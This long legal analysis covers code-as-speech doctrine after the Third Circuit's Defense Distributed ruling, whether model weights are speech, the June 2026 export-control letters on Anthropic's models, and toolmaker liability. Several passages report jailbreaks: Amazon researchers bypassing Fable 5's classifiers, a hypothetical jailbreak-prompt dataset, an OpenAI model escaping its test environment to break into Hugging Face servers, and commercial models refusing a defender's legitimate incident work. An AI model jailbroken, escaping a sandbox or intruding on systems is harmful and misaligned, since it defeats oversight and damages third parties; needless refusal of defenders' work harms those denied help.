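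In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing the files for the state's residents. The company removed them from its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey, except licensed manufacturers, code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company later put the files back online, but it screens out people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged the law in court.

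After a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled on 12 February 2026, in a unanimous opinion by Judge Krause. The court agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that code is not automatically covered, because it always performs a function and sometimes does nothing else. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection must show that the specific use being restricted communicates ideas.

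Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. She wrote that playing and composing music are always expressive, and that a score cannot carry out an unexpressive task merely by being written. She preferred a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank. If the capacity to teach were enough to make an act speech, almost any act would qualify, and a state would need a First Amendment justification to ban the distribution of ransomware.

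She also drew on an older case about a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit had treated the guide as pure expression and contrasted it with aeronautical charts, which convey plenty of information but are used by pilots like a compass. Coverage therefore depends partly on whether people take the material as ideas to consider or rely on it as a tool, and conveying information does not guarantee it.

The Third Circuit told judges to look at five things:

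- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use the code in context;
- who is communicating through it and with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- what the code is for, which may be to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court did not say how much each factor weighs or what to do when they conflict. It also did not apply them to the gun files, because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts. In their complaint, the plaintiffs listed file formats without explaining which of them a printer could use, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. They claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which the judges treated as a conclusion without supporting facts. They also did not make clear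 which files the New Jersey law prohibited. Some were plain text files about federal gun law, and the "files concerning" the Liberator might have been a history of the pistol.

The trial judge had told the plaintiffs what facts were missing and offered them a chance to add them, but they declined. The ruling therefore leaves open whether files for printing guns are speech. It requires people who challenge a restriction on code in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware to describe the code and its uses in some detail before they can get any First Amendment review.

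News coverage differed on who had gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that technology companies now had a better chance of protection because the Third Circuit had accepted that code could be speech. The day before that ruling, CTRLPew, a Florida company that distributes designs for printable guns, had sued California's attorney general. It claimed that its files were "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). Two weeks later a federal judge in Florida became the first outside the Third Circuit to use its five-factor test, and refused the company temporary relief because it too had pleaded too few facts.

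### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, the First Amendment covers source code from the start, and the code's function matters only when the court assesses the government's reasons for regulating it. Under the Third Circuit's rule, function can keep code outside the First Amendment, so the government may never have to give its reasons.

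The order matters because it decides who must prove what at the start of a lawsuit. A programmer in Ohio who challenges a ban on source code can make the government defend it, while one in New Jersey must first persuade a judge that the code expresses something. Blackman and Flores object that this requirement could call for an expert's technical explanation before the plaintiff has had a chance to gather evidence.

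The ruling does conflict with *Junger*, since Krause rejected that decision's reasoning by name. The petition's broader claim, that every other appeal court to consider the question had agreed for 25 years, is weaker. It cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2022 ruling from the appeal court in Washington, but the government had conceded in that case that the code was speech. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered Corley's program, but it also said that instructions to a computer are never speech.

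The complaint's lack of detail could also deter the justices from taking the case. Even if they preferred *Junger*, which was about source code, they would have to decide how its rule applied to design files that the plaintiffs had barely described. Blackman and Flores reply that more technical detail would not remove the disagreement between the courts. Their petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey as a separate question, so the Court could take the case without addressing code.

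New Jersey at first declined to respond. The Supreme Court docket for petition No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its brief opposing the petition on 25 November. By early December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case. The request suggests that at least one justice thought the petition worth considering, but the Court refuses most petitions even after requesting a response. A refusal would leave the Third Circuit's rule in place without endorsing it.

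### Whether model weights are speech

No appeal court has ruled on whether model weights are protected as speech. Serious debate on the question began in March 2024, when the Commerce Department was collecting comments on open models and considering export controls. CDT, Mozilla, EFF and other groups sent it a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). In a footnote, they warned that courts "may find" that controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment, as earlier courts had found for encryption source code, citing *Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

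Rozenshtein replied within two weeks that both cases were about source code, which people write for each other to read. He argued that weights mainly determine how a computer turns an input into an output. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers meant, and a real model has billions of them. He accepted that people can learn from weights by running or analysing them. But a padlock, another of Kerr's examples, isn't speech just because people can learn how it works by taking it apart.

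He considered the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which may deserve protection even though a page of seismograph readings means nothing to most people. He answered that people use weights primarily to run a model, not to describe the world. He also allowed two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using AI at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. And if someone published weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

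Other writers have reached similar conclusions. The Lawfare essay argues that the First Amendment did not bar a California AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. It adds that no human writes weights, because an automated training process produces them. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) call sharing weights conduct rather than speech.

Mark and Scher, who studied how a government could license AI models, expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights. They think a licence requirement for releasing a model would probably survive even if a court protected the weights as speech, because courts would treat the requirement as an administrative prior restraint. Classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint and much harder to defend. The institute that published their paper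 describes the work as a starting point from outside its area of expertise in its summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025).

Rozenshtein relies on comparing weights to object code, as do Mark and Scher, and all three overstate how firmly courts have denied object code protection. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied it protection in *Bernstein*, but the court expressed no opinion on the question. Rozenshtein says that later courts have avoided treating object code as speech, but in Corley's case the Second Circuit treated object code sent from one programmer to another as speech. Even if weights resemble object code, they could therefore still be protected when researchers exchange them.

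The civil-liberties groups' best argument may come from how researchers use weights. In its own longer comment, CDT described a study of racial bias that compared the probabilities a model gave to different adjectives. The researchers could not do this with GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely next words or word fragments. CDT used the example to show that open models help research, not that weights are speech. But it could be evidence under the Third Circuit's second factor, which is how people use the code in context.

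The padlock objection still applies to most such research, because learning something from a model does not mean that its publisher was communicating it. A laboratory would have a stronger case if it released two versions of a model, identical except for one change in training, so that other researchers could confirm a claim about that change. The weights would then be part of a scientific argument between people.

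EFF makes the different argument that freedom of expression depends on access to the best tools, so restricting AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption. This argument would protect users whether or not anyone can read the weights. Its weakness is that most people use AI through a company's website or app, and could still do so if a government banned the release of weights. The Lawfare essay agrees that the First Amendment protects tools for expression to some extent, but less than it protects speech itself.

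Under current case law, a publisher of weights in the Third Circuit should expect trouble showing that the First Amendment covers them, and the question is open elsewhere. If a court did find weights covered, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a law about dangerous capabilities. The result would depend on evidence of danger and on how much harmless publication the law prevented. The Lawfare essay takes no position on whether the California bill was good policy, but it accepts that a regulator might fail that test by rejecting every safety certificate unread or by deliberately setting a standard that no developer could meet.

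### Four files from one project

To see how the five factors might apply, suppose that a university laboratory in Pennsylvania trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It publishes a paper about the method, along with the Python training script, the finished weights and a dataset of 2,000 attack prompts that it used for testing. The state then makes it a crime to distribute any of these without a licence.

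| Factor | Research paper | Training script | Weights file | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose and equations | Source code | Billions of numbers, closer to object code | Mostly English, with some machine-generated strings |
| Use in context | People read it | Programmers read, change and run it | Computers load it; a few researchers analyse it | Software sends them to a model; researchers study them |
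| Who communicates with whom | Authors with readers | Authors with programmers and with a computer | Mainly authors with a computer | Authors with researchers and with a model |
| Purpose | To explain the method | To explain the method and carry it out | To run the model | To test safeguards, or to defeat them |
| What it communicates | The method and results | The exact steps of the method | Little that a person can read directly | Which wordings get past the safeguards |
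| **Does the First Amendment cover it?** | Yes | Probably | Probably not, without proof of expressive use | Probably, for the readable prompts |
| **Law or inference?** | Law | Inference in Pennsylvania; law in the Sixth Circuit | Inference | Inference |

The entries for the five factors are all inference as well, because the Third Circuit has never applied its test to a file.

The test applies to code, so the paper does not have to meet it. Courts have long treated scientific writing as speech, and Bernstein's trial judge ruled that the government could not require him to get a licence to publish his paper. The case for protecting the script as speech is also strong, especially if its comments explain why each step is there. That case would be weaker if the laboratory had released the script only as a packaged tool that users run with one command and never read.

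The attack prompts are the hardest of the four. A prompt that asks a model to play a chemist in a novel is an English sentence, and English sentences are normally speech. But when software sends that sentence to a model, it works as an instruction to a machine, which the Second Circuit said is never speech. The same sentence printed in the paper's appendix shows readers how the attack works. Other attacks are strings of characters that a search program found by trial and error, and these look much more like functional code than sentences do. A court might protect part of the dataset and not the rest.

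Even if the court treated all four files as speech, it might review the restrictions on them differently. A ban on the paper because of what it teaches would face strict scrutiny, and the licence requirement would have to satisfy the rules on prior restraint. The state could defend its control of the script and weights by pointing to what they do, as it did when defending the ban on Corley's program. It would make the same argument about the prompts, and the laboratory would answer that a prompt works only because of what its words mean, so the law targets content. No court has decided between those positions.

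The laboratory would have a stronger position than Defense Distributed if it could describe each file separately and give evidence of who reads it and what they learn. It could gather some of that evidence before release by documenting the script and naming the research questions that other people need the weights to answer. But the test depends on how people use a file as well as what its authors intended, so a note calling the weights a contribution to science would not help much if almost everyone who downloaded them only wanted to run the model.

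## Export controls on AI models and open weights

The Commerce Department can try to restrict a model before the courts decide whether weights are speech. Civilian encryption moved from the Munitions List to the department's export rules in 1996, and in June 2026 the department used those rules against two models from Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company. Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, and customers could use them only over the internet. The action still matters to people who publish weights, because the department claimed that it could restrict a model worldwide by sending its developer a letter.

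### How the export regulations work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to most civilian goods, software and technology from the United States. "Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Most of what the regulations cover can leave the country without a licence. To find out whether a particular export needs one, an exporter has to work through several questions:

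1. Do the regulations apply to the item at all? They leave out most software and technology that someone has published.
2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry on the list has a code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.
3. Which country is it going to? A listed item may need a licence for China and none for Canada.
4. Who will receive it? Some companies and institutions cannot get even ordinary items without a licence.
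5. What will the recipient do with it? In part 744 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, prohibits unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work.

The recipient and use matter even for items that are not on the list. An exporter usually breaks a rule about use only if it knows what the recipient intends. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows is meant for military intelligence in countries including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela.

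BIS can also settle the question itself by notifying an individual company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for a named item or activity. The company can then no longer claim that it didn't know. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers. The government keeps the letters private and often sends them before issuing a public rule.

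If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague there, the regulations treat this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign for this purpose. The rule does not cover object code, so a foreign colleague may run a program even if she would need a licence to read its source code.

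The regulations don't cover published software and technology, apart from the special rules for encryption. An item counts as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and nobody has to ask permission first. A separate exclusion covers the products of fundamental research, which is research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. This exclusion matters most to universities, because it applies before publication.

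### The 2025 rule on weights

BIS first put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Sending these weights abroad required a licence, with exceptions for some companies and allied countries.

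The entry excluded published weights for models of any size. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that an adversary would not bother to steal a model when it could download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

BIS spared open weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish them "currently" outweighed the risks. A later administration could reverse that policy judgment, and BIS did not concede that it lacked the power to control publication. The government also gave up little control at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models then available, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and was below the threshold anyway. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie,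 2026) gives a more practical reason for the exclusion, which is that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and told its officials not to enforce it. Commerce said at the time that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that the agency had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026.

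Reinstating the defunct entry would not have helped Commerce much in June 2026, because the entry controlled the transfer of model weights and Anthropic was not transferring any.

### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both versions share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being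 diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the administration by Friday. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, declined to confirm this when a member of Congress asked him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

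On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including any deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A wilful violation of the export-control statute carries up to 20 years in prison. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but did not set out the evidence for it.

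The letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other people had access to the models it named and could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited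 return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, exempting Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained subject to the requirement. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government knew who would be using it.

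On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his post on X: "A license is no longer required." Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

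### Whether the law supported the first letter

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, concerns emerging technologies. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send letters about the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

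The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only for technology that the government has already identified through a procedure in the same section. That procedure is a regular interagency process that involves the Defense, Energy and State departments and must include a period for public comment.

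Nobody could have completed that procedure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days between their release and the letter. In 2018, Commerce asked for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, and the government might argue that it had identified AI in general then. But a request for comment on a whole field is weak evidence that the government had identified these models, or their ability to find vulnerabilities, as technology to control.

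Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler partly answered at the July hearing, saying that the models had not undergone an interagency review and that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. He may be right about the letters, but his answer does not address the earlier step of identifying the technology.

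The military-intelligence rule requires no such identification, only a finding by BIS that there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in one of the named countries. Mayer Brown thinks the finding had some factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities. But Anthropic reported after the episode that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center is the part of Commerce to which Kessler attributed the government's assessments.

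The letter's worldwide scope is the harder problem for this rule. A rule about spies in Beijing and Moscow does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The government's best answer is that a customer in a friendly country can pass an item on, which export officials call diversion and the regulation mentions. With an online service, a foreign agency might need only a borrowed password. But the same could be said of almost any online product, and Mayer Brown calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented.

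Remote access is a problem for both legal grounds, because both allow controls only on exports and transfers. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

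The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes propose laws to remove a doubt. The government could also argue that a model's answers are technology, and some may be, since they can contain technical information that the regulations control. On that theory, however, whether an export had occurred would depend on the answer, and a request for a poem would need no licence, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled all access. The government could also point to the word "models" in the regulatory definition of technology, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI models.

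The bureau's later practice fits the older view. When it restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, it did so mainly by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that would sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. That control applies to a physical export, and the bureau did not declare that a Chinese customer who logs in to a foreign data centre is receiving an export.

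A court would probably have had serious doubts about the first letter, mainly over remote access. Those doubts are of limited use to someone who publishes weights, because uploading weights for anyone to download sends the file itself abroad. The publisher would have to rely on the publication exclusion.

### The customer's lawsuit and the arrangements since

No court ruled on any of this while the controls were in force. Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed suit in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian software developers who work from Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports Legion's claim that the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because it would permanently fall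 behind competitors.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger cannot ask a judge to overturn a decision just because it was unreasonable. The main arguments left are that the agency lacked the power to make the decision or violated the Constitution. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and indicated that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

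Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. A court usually dismisses a lawsuit when there is nothing left to set aside, but the case can continue if the defendant is free to repeat the conduct. Legion could argue that this exception applies, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Unless a judge agrees, the legal theory behind the letter may remain untested, like the theory that Zimmermann had exported PGP.

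Some critics thought the government had singled out Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in that separate dispute. The ruling does not establish why Commerce acted in June.

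As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It has also promised to let government testers try its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

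Other developers deal with the government under an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked what would compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat makes the framework less than fully voluntary.

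### Open weights before and after release

Published weights are in a much better legal position than a hosted model. The military-intelligence rule covers only items subject to the EAR, and published technology and software are not. A researcher in Ohio can therefore download an open model, email the file to a colleague in Shanghai and discuss its workings with foreign students without an export licence for the weights.

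That protection applies only if the public can get the weights and pass them on. Some laboratories share sensitive models only with vetted researchers, and forbid them to share the models further. This is often the more careful choice, but weights released this way probably do not count as published. The regulations would then still apply to them, and the laboratory would have less protection from export law than one that carelessly posts everything on an open website.

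The exclusion also does not cover everything people do with published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, clarified that Americans may need a licence for certain activities even when the item involved is outside the EAR. These include supporting foreign military intelligence in the countries that the rule covers. Someone who posts weights for the whole world does not need that licence merely because a Chinese intelligence agency might download them. If the agency then asks for help adapting the model to its work, and the researcher knows who is asking, giving that help may be a crime.

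The hardest case is a letter that requires an export licence and arrives before release, because the publication exclusion does not apply to weights until they are public. Suppose a company plans to release a model's weights on Monday and receives such a letter on Friday. The company could argue that it needs no permission to publish, and that the weights leave the regulations as soon as they are public. The government would answer that the letter took effect while the weights were still controlled, and that the first upload to a public server was an unlicensed export. The regulations do not clearly settle this, and no court has decided it. The company could also raise the First Amendment, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, agrees that the status of weights as speech is unclear.

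Few publishers would want to test the argument by publishing without a licence. Unlike Zimmermann in 1991, they would have received an official letter about the licence requirement, and prosecutors could use that letter to show that they had acted wilfully.

The government can send such a letter only if it knows about the release in time. A laboratory that offers its model for testing under the voluntary framework gives the government that notice, so open-weight developers have a reason to avoid the testing that might find a dangerous flaw. Commerce could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could list the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List, so that developers would know in advance which models need a licence.

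A letter to the developer would achieve little after an open-weight release. Anthropic switched off both models in an evening, and nineteen days later it brought Fable 5 back with a better classifier. A developer of open weights cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded or add a classifier to them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also get around an open model's safeguards with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Officials who want to stop an open release therefore have to act before it, when they know least about how people will use the model.

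Foreign staff are another concern before publication. The June letter shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's best models for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of their engineers. This probably overstates the effect, because employees who have become citizens or permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR. But a laboratory could lose much of a team overnight, including people it needs to fix the problem that prompted the letter.

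### A university group with a foreign student

Suppose a professor at an American university and her doctoral student, an Indian citizen on a student visa, train a small model to study how models deceive their users. They plan to publish a paper along with the code and weights. An American company has lent them the weights of one of its unreleased models for comparison, on condition that they keep those weights confidential.

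| What the student does | No letter | A letter worded like that of 12 June names the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and studies the group's own model | No licence, because this is fundamental research | The group has a good argument that the letter cannot apply |
| Studies the weights that the company lent | Normally no licence for an Indian citizen | Licence needed |
| Asks questions of a company's hosted model | No licence | Licence needed, if remote access is an export |
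| Uploads the group's weights to a public site | No licence | Disputed |
| Downloads them again after publication | No licence | No licence, because they are published |

The group's ordinary work carries little export-control risk. No entry on the Commerce Control List now covers weights themselves, and unlisted technology can normally go to India without a licence. The group would need to look more closely at a student who comes from an embargoed country or has ties to a military-intelligence agency.

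The group can still accidentally lose the fundamental research exclusion, its best protection, if a company funds the project and the professor agrees to let the company veto publication. A short review to check the paper for the sponsor's confidential information usually doesn't affect the exclusion. The lent weights never qualified, because the exclusion covers what a project produces, not controlled material brought into it. The group should therefore keep the two sets of weights apart and record who has access to each.

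Suppose a letter about the group's own model arrives a week before publication. The professor could answer that her weights are the product of fundamental research, which the EAR do not cover, so a letter under the military-intelligence rule cannot control them. She would have a stronger case than a company that had kept its model secret. Commerce could reply that its power over emerging technology comes from a statute, which does not require it to respect an exclusion that the department wrote itself. But the statute requires the department to impose such controls under the EAR, which supports the professor's argument.

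She would still be wise to delay the upload while the university's lawyers contact BIS. The student should stop working with the weights in the meantime, which could delay his doctorate by months. If the department insisted, the university could apply for a licence or sue. Documents from before the letter would then matter a great deal, especially a grant proposal that promised open publication and a contract that gave no sponsor a veto.

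### Whether encryption is a good guide to AI

EFF and Coin Center, an American group that defends cryptocurrency developers, see the restrictions on AI models as a repeat of the fight over encryption. EFF argues that the June controls kept developers and security teams from using the best models to find and fix vulnerabilities, while attackers would soon have models nearly as good. It also objects that models with similar abilities faced no export controls.

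Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* draws its lesson from the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and could have unlocked with a spare key. Criminals and hostile states would never have used it voluntarily, so it would have weakened security only for the people who complied. The essay compares this to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking abilities, escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried using to investigate refused to process the attack commands, so it finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that ran on its own machines.

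The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights. It is weaker evidence about export controls, because the commercial models refused due to safeguards that the companies had chosen themselves, and would have refused even without the June letters.

People who doubt the comparison argue that encryption only keeps a criminal's messages secret, while a model that finds a hole in a bank's software and writes the code to exploit it does part of the crime for him. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. EFF also accepts that the risks may eventually justify limited regulation.

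Cost is the other difference. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP mostly on his own, whereas a leading AI model takes an enormous investment in computing power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, made this point in a public argument with Coin Center. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he also called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, in his view, they discourage investment in the next generation of models. Coin Center replied that the internet needed vast investment too, and that companies made fortunes from it even though its basic protocols were open to everyone. Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. However, the argument is about who will pay for future models, so it does little to show whether an export control on an existing one would work.

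Scarce computing power helps the case for controls more directly, because it limits how many organisations can train a leading model. In 1991 the government could not have known that a programmer in Colorado was about to release PGP. Today it can easily find out which companies have data centres full of advanced chips, and it can restrict where the chips go. This advantage shrinks once training is finished. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and running or adapting them takes far less computing power than training does. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

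Foreign supply weakened the export controls on encryption, and it may weaken controls on AI models too. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They also say it was no coincidence that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter, but the letter can have influenced only the timing and advertising, because Z.ai cannot have trained the model in a day. Anthropic's tests are more relevant. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, then the behaviour in Amazon's report was already available in a model that anyone could download, and a letter to an American company could not change that.

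This does not show that foreign models can match everything Mythos 5 does. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. A control on a model with a real lead might give defenders some months to repair their systems if they kept access to the model, but the letter of 12 June ended their access too.

The dispute has since spread to foreign models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, as Lawfare reports. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as everyone else to reduce foreseeable risks.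 The encryption controls are no guide to designing such a duty, because they required Zimmermann to get permission before sending PGP abroad but did not require him to test it for harm.

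## When a toolmaker answers for what users do

Zimmermann got into legal trouble because his program went abroad, whether or not anyone there used it for harm. An author can also get into legal trouble for what users do with a tool the author released lawfully. In such cases, American prosecutors mostly rely on the doctrines of conspiracy and aiding and abetting. Both depend on what the author intended, so much of the evidence comes from outside the code.

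### What prosecutors have to prove

Federal law punishes people who intentionally help with a crime as severely as those who commit it. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* calls this a hidden feature of virtually every federal criminal statute. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.1 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(a))*, a model instruction that judges in the western states read to juries, prosecutors must prove four things:

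1. Somebody else committed the crime.
2. The defendant helped, advised or encouraged that person with at least one element of it.
3. The defendant intended to facilitate the crime.
4. The defendant acted before the crime was complete.

A toolmaker can be guilty of helping a hacker even if prosecutors never identify the hacker. Helping with one part of the crime is enough, so a program that only hides a virus from antivirus software can count as help with breaking into a computer.

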